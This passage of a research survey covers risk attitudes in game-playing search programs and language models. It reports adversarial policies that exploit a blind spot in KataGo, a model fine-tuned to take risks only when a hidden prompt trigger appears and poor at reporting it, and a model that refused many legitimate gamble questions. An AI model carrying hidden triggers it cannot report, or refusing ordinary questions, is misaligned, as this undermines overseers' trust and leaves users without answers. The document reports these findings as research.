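where n is the number of times the search has continued past a step and N is the number of visits to that step. Working back from the end, the eighth step needs about 8,000 visits, the seventh 28,000 and the sixth more than 10¹⁵. The fifth needs a number of visits with more than 800 billion digits. The paper itself gives a figure of 10^156,837 rounds for a variant that explores more, but the algebra behind it has a slip (the exponents should add up as 1 + 2 + 4, not 1 + 2 + 3), and the figure does not survive the correction.

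*Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) reports that UCT began choosing the misleading moves in a similar tree once the tree was ten steps deep. Here the search was too cautious. A few poor results steered it away from an option worth pursuing, as in the hot stove effect.

The puzzle's reward is at the end of a single path. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) point out in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that a winning plan in a two-player game has to answer every reply the opponent could make, so it leads to many winning endings. They found a different problem in artificial two-player games, where more search could make decisions worse. This happened under every setting they tested when each wrong move threw away a won game, and almost disappeared when only half of the wrong moves did.

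A game with two moves per position shows why. Suppose the program is winning, and whenever a player is winning, one of that player's two moves keeps the win and the other gives it away. These are the shares of positions that are won for the program after each further reply by the opponent:

| Opponent's replies so far | After the right first move | After the wrong first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
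| 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 3 | 69% | 66% |

If a search spreads its effort evenly, the two moves become harder to tell apart as it goes deeper, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimate that in 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed who was winning. They did not test whether more search makes play worse in chess itself.

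### How a weak opponent beats superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network with tree search and learned by playing against itself. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but only with a two-stone head start, according to Guancha's *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI* (2026).

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The program loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that rarely occurs in self-play, where KataGo fails to detect that a large group of its stones is in danger.

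| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

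KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says KataGo was still confident many moves after the loss had become irreversible.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

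### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions like those the attack exploited. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the retrained KataGo, which was searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. One put a program through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each repaired program lost to a newly trained attacker:

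| Repair | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on dangerous positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Same version, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on dangerous positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Same program and same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Same program, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
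| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row found a new weakness, while the others exploited variations of the old one. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer describes the new weakness as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why more search fixes it fairly easily. More search also nearly eliminated one variation of the old weakness (the 4% in the table). Against other variations, searching even 65,536 positions per move was not enough.

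The developer blames a shortage of examples. Self-play rarely produces the dangerous positions, which differ from one another in many tactically important ways. What the network learns from ordinary fights, or from one variation of these positions, does not carry over well to the others. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attacker took little computing power, but finding new attackers to train against took 18 times as much as the defense.

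In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer networks in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Starting from 24 positions in which the danger had already arisen, their program lost 24% of games to the original attacker, while a purely convolutional program lost 70%. However, they did not train a new attacker against their program, and earlier repairs had failed against newly trained attackers.

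An experimental KataGo feature from October 2025 addresses blind spots through the search. When a user explores a line and KataGo finds a good move it had missed, it can use that discovery when analyzing earlier positions, according to the release notes collected with KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). The user still has to lead KataGo to the blind spot, and the feature was off by default when it came out.

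### Rare by chance, or sought by an opponent

Suppose one ordinary game in 100,000 reaches a position that KataGo misjudges, and KataGo always loses from there. This blind spot would make it lose one game in 100,000 against ordinary opponents, but 97% of games against an attacker who can force such a position that often. A test of a million ordinary games would give a good estimate of how often the blind spot matters in ordinary play, but almost no information about how often an attacker could exploit it.

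The correct weight for a bad outcome therefore depends on what causes it. In the example with the solid and risky moves, an opponent would choose the one losing reply, so the risky move is worth −1. If a ten-sided die determined the reply, the risky move would be worth +0.8, and refusing it would be too cautious. A planner that treats chance as an opponent would never send the delivery robot through the crowd, even on the last trip of its contract, because it would count a 1% risk of a crash as a certainty.

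The Go losses are mainly errors of evaluation. A program that estimates its chance of winning at 99% has no reason to change its strategy, and KataGo defended itself against the original attacker once training had corrected its estimates of those positions. Risk preferences also matter little in Go. When only winning counts, the best policy is to maximize the chance of winning, because no larger prize could justify a greater risk of defeat.

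Averaging can cause misweighting in the strict sense. In the example, the search has already valued the tenth reply at −1 but gives it only a tenth of the influence on the decision, when that reply alone should determine it. Such misweighting was probably not the main problem in the chess experiments, where UCT mostly failed to find the winning line.

Self-play also weights positions by how often they arise between copies of the same program. This is reasonable preparation for an opponent who plays like the program, but it gives the program almost no practice in positions that only an attacker would seek out.

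## Language models choosing between gambles

Go programs play only to win, so their defeats reveal little about how they weigh gains against risks. Language models allow a more direct test. Researchers can describe a gamble, including its odds and prizes, and ask the model to choose between it and a sure amount. Because the prompt states the odds and the model only has to choose, a false belief about the danger or poor execution can't explain its answer.

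### Finding the price of a gamble

Economists describe a person's attitude to a gamble by its certainty equivalent, the sure amount the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. They usually find it with a price list, a series of choices between the same gamble and a rising sure amount. The certainty equivalent lies where the person switches to the sure amount.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* adapts this method to language models. Its main gamble pays 20 tokens, an invented currency, with a probability of 50% and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 10 tokens on average. The researchers offered each model sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, 50 times each. They then fitted a curve to the answers,

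P(model takes the sure amount x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bx))),

and read off the certainty equivalent as −a/b, the amount at which this probability is one half.

The sure amounts on the list are one token apart, so a risk-neutral model's estimated switch point can differ slightly from 10. Such a model takes the gamble when the sure amount is 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when it is 11. At 10 the two are equally good, and most recent models take the sure amount. They therefore switch between 9 and 10, at about 9.5 on the fitted curve.

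GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, so it would usually accept 8 sure tokens instead of a gamble worth 10. The figure rose to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is neutral on this scale. The trend was less regular among smaller models, and GPT-5.4 nano was still at 7.06, but every size of GPT-5.6 was within half a token of neutral.

These numbers can be converted into relative risk aversion, the measure on which 0 means maximizing expected wealth and 1 means maximizing long-run growth. A player who owns nothing except the prize, and whose risk aversion r is below 1, has a certainty equivalent of

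20 × (1/2)^(1/(1 − r)).

Setting this to 7.57 gives a risk aversion of about 0.29. A Kelly player, who maximizes growth, would accept any sure amount instead of the gamble, because the gamble has a 50% chance of leaving nothing. On this reading, GPT-4.1 was cautious compared with an expected-value maximizer but very bold compared with a Kelly player.

Part of the change seems to come from calculating expected values. The earlier GPT models were closer to neutral when the prompt showed all the sure amounts together, or when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, and both make expected values easier to compare. The researchers suspect that newer models calculate the expected value every time. That would also explain why their answers no longer depend on the wording, since the calculation gives the same result for any phrasing.

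But the older models could often do the calculation too. The researchers collected 13,538 answers in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value, mostly in realistic scenarios, and had two other language models classify the reasoning. All but three models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and the value was rarely wrong. The older models had calculated the expected value but chose against it because of the scenario. Among answers that followed the expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

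This shift could help or hurt a model that faces ruin. A model that calculates will weight a disaster by its stated size and probability, but will ignore any disaster missing from the numbers. A model that is risk-neutral on each gamble would also stake everything on Peters's coin toss, which raises average wealth but impoverishes nearly everyone who keeps playing.

### Larger sums and other people's money

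A second price list tested whether the models' caution depends on the size of the stakes. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The prompt stated the expected value, so the models did not have to calculate it. The table shows what share of the expected value each model would give up to avoid the gamble. The last column converts these shares into relative risk aversion, again assuming the player has no other wealth.

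| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million | Implied risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.75 rising to 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 rising to 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 rising to 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 rising to 0.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | under 4% | under 4% | near 0 |

At the top of the range, Claude Sonnet 5 would take about $7.6 million for certain instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked perfectly risk-neutral when gambling with tokens, would take about $9.2 million.

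Growing more cautious as the stakes rise need not be an error. Suppose a person with savings of $1 million wants to maximize the logarithm of their wealth. A $10 gamble hardly changes their wealth, so they should value it at almost exactly its average payoff. The $10 million gamble would leave them with $6 million or $16 million, which is as good to them as having √(6 × 16), or $9.8 million, for certain. Subtracting their savings makes the gamble worth $8.8 million, 12% less than its average payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers roughly follow this pattern. Valuing a $10 gamble at 5% or 10% below its average payoff is harder to justify for anyone with savings.

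A trial with small sums does not predict how a model will behave with large ones. A fund manager who tested a model on $1,000 and then gave it the whole portfolio would find it more cautious than expected. These gambles also carry no risk of ruin, since the worst outcome is a smaller gain.

Some models are also more careful on behalf of people. In the token game, the researchers told each model that the tokens were for itself, for a human or for another AI system:

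| Model | Certainty equivalent, for itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 would give up about a fifth of the gamble's value to spare a person the risk. They may be estimating what people want, since most people are risk-averse. Attaching a consequence to the tokens, such as extra computing power for the AI or $10 per token for the human, also usually increased caution, with 18 of 20 reliable shifts toward the sure amount. None of these changes affected GPT-5.6 Sol's choices.

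### Claude Opus 5 and the limits of the method

Claude Opus 5 is the main exception to the trend toward neutrality. Its certainty equivalent in the token game varied from one play to the next with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, while the three other current models in that comparison stayed below 0.04. Showing it all the sure amounts together instead of separately moved its answer by about 1.5 tokens. (The paper calls these figures stability scores, but a higher score means a less stable model.)

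One of the study's realistic scenarios makes the model the manager of a teachers' pension fund. In one version, it chooses between a fund that returns 5.5% a year for ten years and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. A dollar grows to $1.71 in the safe fund and to either $3.11 or $1.22 in the risky one, an average of $2.16. Even a manager who maximized the expected growth rate would choose the risky fund, because the geometric mean of its outcomes, √(3.11 × 1.22), is $1.95. A manager would prefer the safe fund only with a relative risk aversion above about 2.2.

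Claude Opus 5 often chose the safe fund anyway. Its stated reasons were that pensions are fixed promises and that a shortfall would hurt retirees, who can't start again, much more than a surplus would help them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were neutral nearly everywhere else, also became cautious here. A pension fund manager has a target to meet, and so can reasonably turn down a gamble with a higher average return. On that view, the cautious answers are sound if the safe return is enough to meet the promises. In some replies at a safe return of 5%, Claude Opus 5 raised the possibility that it wasn't enough, and in one of these it chose the risky fund for that reason.

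In another scenario, an AI system can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10, which averages 45. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol treated autonomy as a quantity to maximize and chose according to the average. Claude Opus 5 took the 14, which the method records as extreme risk aversion. But it wrote in its answer that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight would catch its errors. A chooser who sees no benefit in a larger prize will refuse the gamble without disliking risk. The researchers acknowledge this general weakness, because a certainty equivalent reflects both the chooser's attitude to risk and how much they want more of the good. They also warn that a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice.

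The next version, Claude Opus 5.5, could not be placed on the scale because it refused so many of the questions, and a refusal has no certainty equivalent. It refused every question about tokens for itself and 69% of those about tokens for a human. On the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Refusals like these seem to be a reaction to the prompt's wording.

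### When the bad outcome is a disaster

In the scenarios closest to ruin, the low outcome crosses a stated threshold and triggers a definite event, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Models avoided the gamble in these scenarios even when it had the higher expected value, and rewording the scenario had little effect. In three such scenarios, rewording shifted the certainty equivalent by 0.01 to 0.06 of the distance between the worst and best outcomes, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in three scenarios where the low outcome was only a lower number, such as less revenue.

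The researchers' tentative explanation is that a stated, irreversible consequence leaves some models with only one defensible rule, which is never to cross the threshold. When no such consequence is stated, the model has to decide each time whether calculation or restraint is appropriate.

These answers are evidence that language models don't generally ignore disaster, at least when it is spelled out, but they don't show that the models weigh it correctly. Almost any careful player would refuse an even chance of losing a bank. A model that follows an absolute rule would refuse a one-in-a-million chance just as firmly, as a Kelly player refuses any chance of losing everything, and that would often be too cautious. Only a test with lower probabilities can show whether a model is following such a rule or judging the risk, and nearly all the gambles in this study have even odds. The researchers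 name rare, extreme outcomes as the cases that most need further work.

### Bids on the St. Petersburg game

A famous puzzle from the eighteenth century does involve tiny probabilities, though of gains. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Its expected value is

2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

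which has no limit. People nevertheless offer only small amounts to play.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models for the most they would pay. With some randomness in the answers, the median bid was $10 and 26 models gave a finite amount. With less randomness, the median was $20. By themselves, these bids look like those of cautious people.

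The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value to $21. All but two or three models bid $21. Since the median bid for the unlimited game was $10 in one of the two conditions, at least a dozen models must have offered more for the limited game than for the original. No attitude to risk can justify this, because the unlimited game pays at least as much however the coin falls. The models likely bid this way because they can calculate an expected value for the limited game but not for the unlimited one, so for the unlimited game they chose a number that sounded reasonable.

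Two other versions gave the player a bankroll. In one, the player had $10,000 and could play 100 times at the same price each time. About half of the models bid $100 a game, which commits the whole bankroll. A typical player would get back less than $1,000 from the 100 games, and fewer than 1 player in 50 would recover the $10,000. An expected-value maximizer would still accept that price, because the game's expected value is higher than any price.

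In the other version, Huang and colleagues told the model that it had $100, or $10,000, and asked it to bid on a single game. They placed 13 of the 28 models in a category they define by bids close to the full amount. Someone who pays $10,000 for one game has a 1 in 8,192 chance of getting the money back, and half the time gets $2. Whether this bid undervalues ruin depends on the standard, as it does when someone stakes everything on a favorable coin toss. The bid is disastrous by the standard of growth, and a player with a risk aversion of ½ would also refuse it.

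These results have limitations. The models had to reply with a single number, and most ran with extended reasoning off. Some models may have read the question as a request for the theoretical answer. Asking them to imagine being human moved 23 of 112 response patterns closer to what the researchers expect of people and left 73 unchanged. Huang and colleagues did not test people on the same questions, so "human" here refers to patterns from earlier research.

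### Whether a model has one attitude to risk

If a model were cautious in one setting and bold in another, its choices on a price list would be little help in predicting its behavior elsewhere. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, looked for a lasting attitude to risk in six models and 100 people. The participants did three tasks: steering a drone past obstacles in uncertain wind, assigning urgency levels to patients, and dividing money between investments. Each time, they rated how dangerous the situation was, then chose one of five actions, from very cautious to very aggressive.

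This design separates an agent's perception of danger from its response. When two agents rate a situation as equally dangerous but act differently, the researchers treat this as a difference in attitude to risk. For each agent, they fitted a curve that predicts its action from its danger rating and used the area under the curve as the agent's boldness score.

Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest of the six in the drone task but the most cautious with patients and investments. Including it lowers the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others from 1 to 0.33. How sharply a model's actions changed as the perceived danger rose also varied by task.

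The price lists give further reason to doubt that models can be ranked by caution across tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 was neutral and Claude Opus 5 slightly cautious when the stakes were tokens for the model itself, but Claude Sonnet 5 was clearly the more cautious when the stakes were millions of dollars. A ranking may hold across some tasks, but it can reverse even between two similar tests with stated odds.

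How models change from one generation to the next also depends on the type of question. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave several families of models a large set of experiments that psychologists and economists designed to reveal human biases. On questions about preferences, more advanced or larger models answered more like people. On questions about beliefs, such as how to update a probability, advanced large models often answered rationally. Instructing the models to decide rationally reduced the biases. The finding on preferences seems to conflict with the trend toward risk-neutral certainty equivalents, since most people are not risk-neutral. However, the paper's first draft dates from January 2025, before the GPT-5 models, for which that trend is clearest.

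A language model can state sound probabilities and still choose badly. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes an investment experiment in which the prompt contained cues irrelevant to the payoffs. The cues changed the models' recommendations, but the models' stated probabilities stayed close to what the laws of probability imply, so the error must arise in the step from belief to choice. By contrast, Yamin and colleagues found that changing the stakes changed the probabilities that small models stated.

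### Odds learned from results

Outside of experiments, an agent isn't given the exact odds and has to learn them from what happens. People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read a description of a gamble, but choose as if rare outcomes mattered too little when they learn about the same gamble by trying it repeatedly. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues drew attention to this contrast in 2004, and psychologists call it the description–experience gap.

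Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between described gambles, covers the first half. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight. A common formula for the weight is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should. With γ at 0.79, a 1% chance counts as 2.6%, a 10% chance as 15% and a 50% chance as 48%. When γ is above 1, small probabilities count for less than they should.

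The second half of the gap has several possible causes. People may draw too few samples to encounter the rare event, or a bad early result may make them avoid that option from then on (the hot stove effect). Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, ruled out both with a 100-round game. In each round the player chose between a gamble and a safe option that paid nothing, then saw what both would have paid. An event with a 10% chance occurs about ten times in 100 rounds, and the player could learn about the gamble even while avoiding it.

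One gamble paid 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise lost 10, for an average of −0.1. The other lost 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise paid 10, for an average of +0.1. Some models received the earlier rounds as an ordinary conversation, while others received a complete list of past results before every choice.

| Player | Chose the gamble with a rare loss (a bad bet) | Chose the gamble with a rare gain (a good bet) |
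|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, conversation | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, conversation | 85% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 16% |
| People | 71% | 28% |
| Someone who always picks the last round's winner | 90% | 10% |

Both the models and the people took the bad bet too often and the good bet not often enough, so both underweighted the rare event. But the models more often picked whichever option had just done better, doing so in 78% to 91% of rounds on average across the tasks, compared with 67% for people. The models mostly avoided the gamble right after a loss of 10, but one round later they chose almost as if the loss had never happened.

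People remember rare events for longer. Their sensitivity to a rare loss was lowest three rounds after it occurred, then slowly rose again, as if another loss were becoming due. A surprise also made them more likely to switch in either direction, and some moved to the gamble just after it had lost 10 points. Psychologists explain this as a search for patterns in a sequence that has none.

The models' habit would be especially dangerous with larger losses. A player who picks whichever option did better in the last round takes the bad bet 90% of the time, whether the rare loss is 10 points or 10,000, because the size of the difference doesn't affect the choice. Horowitz and Plonsky did not test larger losses, and the models they used are small and date from 2024. Their results show that a model can neglect a rare loss even when it has ample evidence of it.

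Later models with more training in reasoning do better. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, which compared stated odds with lists of past payoffs, tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles. One pair was a 10% chance of $7 and a 20% chance of $4. Each pair also appeared with losses in place of gains.

The models fell into two groups. With both formats combined (stated odds and past payoffs), the choices of the leading reasoning models had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who maximizes expected value. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning. The conversational models' choices also changed with the order of the options and with whether the question was framed as gains or losses. When past payoffs replaced the stated odds, the choices of both the conversational models and the smaller reasoning models moved sharply away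 from the expected-value player's.

Training in mathematical reasoning seems to account for much of the split between conversational and reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while a version of the same size trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Asking for mathematics in the prompt did not have the same effect. Most conversational models chose more rationally when they had to give a one-sentence explanation, but their choices often got worse again when the explanation had to be mathematical.

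The experiment can't settle whether the models overweight rare outcomes, because three pairs of gambles are too few to distinguish overweighting from underweighting. The researchers fitted the prospect-theory formula to each model's choices and, for the stated odds, obtained a γ of 0.82 for the Qwen model trained for mathematics and 1.16 for Olmo-3-32B-Think. Taken literally, these values mean that the Qwen model overweights small probabilities and Olmo underweights them, but the two models' choices had a correlation of at least 0.98.

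The same difficulty arises for people. One version of the model gave a γ of 0.79 for the human participants, while another fitted their choices about equally well with a γ of 0.13. At 0.13, the formula gives a 10% chance less weight than a 1% chance, which makes no sense as a description of how anyone weighs chances. The researchers recommend treating the fitted numbers as rough summaries.

### What a test of rare losses would need

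None of these studies tests a model on a large loss with a stated probability below 5%. The price lists use even odds, the lowest probability in the other gambles with losses is 10%, and the rare outcomes in the St. Petersburg game are all gains. Results at even odds are a poor guide to how models treat rare, large losses, because decision rules that produce similar choices at even odds can produce very different ones when a large loss is unlikely.

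Suppose a player owns $1 million and could lose $900,000 of it. The table shows the most the player should pay to remove that risk under each of four rules. The second rule uses the prospect-theory weights with γ at 0.79 and is otherwise neutral.

| Rule | Even chance of the loss | 1-in-1,000 chance of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected wealth | $450,000 | $900 |
| The same, with distorted probabilities | $433,000 | $3,800 |
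| Maximize growth (risk aversion 1) | $684,000 | $2,300 |
| Risk aversion of 2 | $818,000 | $8,900 |

The player with distorted probabilities is almost indistinguishable from the neutral player at even odds, but pays more than four times as much at odds of 1 in 1,000. So a model could look neutral on every price list used so far and still greatly overpay to avoid a rare disaster, or pay almost nothing if its distortion ran the other way.

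Distorted probabilities and ordinary risk aversion can both lead a player to pay a few thousand dollars, so the payment alone would not identify the cause. Changing the size of the loss while keeping the odds at 1 in 1,000 would tell them apart. If the possible loss were only $9,000, both risk-averse players would pay about $9, the same as the neutral player, because the loss is small compared with their wealth. The player with distorted probabilities would pay $38.

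## Retraining language models to change their attitude to risk

GPT-5.6 is closer to risk-neutral than GPT-4.1, but they differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which part of their training mattered. Researchers can learn more by training copies of one model on different data and testing every copy on the same gambles.

### Caution from lessons in ethics

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found in *AI as Decision-Maker* that, among 50 language models, those with higher safety or ethics ratings tended to be more risk-averse. To test whether ethics training could cause this caution, they fine-tuned five models, training each a little further on 178 questions designed to make a model harmless, helpful and honest. Each question came with a good and a bad answer. In one, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the good answer is a refusal. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its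 appetite for risk by 2% to 8%.

An earlier version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), gives details for Mistral 7B, a small model that had received little ethics training. The researchers trained a separate copy on each of the three principles, using about 60 questions for each, and another copy on all three together. They then offered each copy $10 and let it bet any part of the money, with an even chance of doubling the bet or losing it.

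| Ethics training | Average stake over 100 trials |
|---|---|
| None | $6.98 |
| Harmlessness only | $5.00 |
| Helpfulness only | $4.98 |
| All three principles | $1.82 |

When asked directly, the copy trained on all three principles called itself risk-averse 98% of the time. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the original model mostly called itself risk-neutral or risk-loving.)

This bet gains nothing on average. A risk-neutral player is indifferent to the size of the stake and a risk-averse player should stake nothing, so even the most cautious copy staked more than a risk-averse player would. The 2025 version uses a better bet, which wins two and a half times the stake with a probability of 33% and otherwise loses it, for an average gain of 15.5 cents per dollar staked. For the fastest growth, a player with only $10 should stake the Kelly fraction of 6.2%, or 62 cents, while a player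 with large savings could reasonably stake the whole $10. Whether a low stake is too cautious depends on how much other money the model assumes it has, which the question doesn't specify.

The caution carried over to a more realistic choice between a stock index fund and government bonds. Given average returns from non-recession periods, the original model put 54% in stocks and the copy with all three principles put in 35%. Given returns from recessions, they put in 43% and 4% respectively, so the retrained copy still responded to the returns, and more strongly than the original. It also staked less than the other copies when the researchers told it to be risk-loving.

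Ouyang and colleagues also had the models read companies' earnings calls and judge whether each firm planned to raise or cut its investment, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the copy trained on all three principles. The copy's scores were also no longer a statistically significant predictor of the firms' spending. The researchers see this as excessive caution that could lead to underinvestment. But the models were judging what a company intended to do, not deciding whether to take a risk, and "no information is provided" and "no change" both score 0. The training may have made the model worse at finding information in the calls.

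These experiments show that fine-tuning caused the shift, but it is less clear which feature of it was responsible. The combined set had about three times as many questions as each of the others, so the extra caution could come from more training rather than from combining the principles. The copy trained on harmlessness staked exactly $5 in all 100 trials, which looks more like a stock reply than a judgment about the bet. Training another copy on 180 questions unrelated to ethics would help separate these explanations.

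### A general lean toward risk or safety

Training can also target risky choices directly. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained some language models to always choose the riskier of two options in various invented situations, and others to always choose the safer one. The training examples didn't identify which option was riskier. When asked afterward, the models could accurately describe themselves as risk-taking or cautious.

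Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated this with Gemma 3 12B to find out what the training had changed. They froze the original network and trained only a small add-on, then recorded the add-on's output while the model read different texts. The output pointed along almost the same line whether the text was a training example or an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. In the model trained to be safe, the words most closely associated with that direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Adding a single fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity was at least as effective as the add-on at producing the same self-descriptions.

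The researchers hypothesize that the model already had a general concept of risk, which the training only strengthened or weakened. If so, a model can become bolder without learning anything about how to weigh a loss against its probability. Its boldness could extend to rare disasters absent from the training data, though this experiment did not test that.

Self-descriptions may also miss a conditional habit. In another version of the training, Gemma learned almost perfectly to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Unlike the models in the original study, however, it was poor at reporting that it had such a trigger.

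### What developers' own training changes

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared models at different stages of training, including base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow requests. They gave each model a 13-question survey that financial planners use, on which a higher score means more willingness to take risks, and repeated it with prompts that encouraged boldness or caution. They also collected the models' choices between pairs of gambles and looked for the economic formula that best predicted those choices.

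| Model | Survey score, neutral prompt | Bold prompt | Cautious prompt | Gamble choices predicted by the best formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
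| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |

With the neutral prompt, instruction tuning lowered the scores by only two to four points, and every model stayed in the survey's "average" band. Tuning had a larger effect on how far prompts could shift a model's scores, and it made choices between gambles more predictable. The low figure for the mathematics model is surprising, since *Mind the (DH) Gap!* found that a similar model chose much like an expected-value maximizer.

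The small change in the neutral scores is a reason not to read too much into the Mistral result. Fine-tuning experiments show that a modest amount of data can change a model's attitude to risk. They don't show what caused that attitude in the first place, because the models people use have had far more training, of many kinds, and the effects of one part may cancel those of another. To identify the original cause, a developer would have to repeat the training with one part left out.

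### Prompting compared with training

Prompting can change a model's attitude to risk with less effort than retraining. According to *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), GPT-4o was risk-neutral by default, but giving it different personality traits made it risk-averse or risk-seeking. Making a model adopt a particular degree of caution is harder. Wang, Li and Chen invented several players with exact preferences, including one who maximized the average logarithm of the payoff, as a Kelly player would. They showed the models up to 40 of a player's choices and asked them to choose the same way in new gambles, but showing them more choices did not help.

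Training the models on the same kind of examples did change their attitude to risk. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the player's choice, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to favor that choice over the alternative. Across all the players and models, the models trained with supervised fine-tuning matched 58% to 97% of new choices, and those trained with DPO matched 85% to 98%. For the logarithmic player, DPO reached 85% to 92%. A perfect copy of that player would reach 94%, because the players' choices were partly random.

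The learned preferences carried over to gambles with four options instead of two, though with somewhat lower accuracy. They carried over less well to other areas of life. On a survey about everyday risks, the models' answers changed most for financial risks and little for health, ethics, recreation and social life. The model trained to be most risk-seeking also rated risky situations as less dangerous, so training on choices alone had apparently changed its assessment of danger as well as its response to it.

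Prompts can be more precise when they state a rule instead of giving examples. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) put a written description of a risk-averse character, including its exact utility formula, into the prompts of four newer models. All four followed it well. But this works only while the description stays in the prompt, so the researchers also trained the character into the models.

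### The case for risk-averse agents

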